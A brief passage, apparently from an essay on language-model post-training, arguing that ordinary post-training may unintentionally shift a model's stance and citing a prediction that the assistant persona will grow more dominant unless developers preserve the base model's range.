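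Developers may not be able to choose so precisely, because ordinary post-training could change the stance without anyone intending it. *What would it mean if assistants are privileged* predicts that the assistant persona will probably become more dominant as post-training grows, unless developers try to preserve the base model's range.
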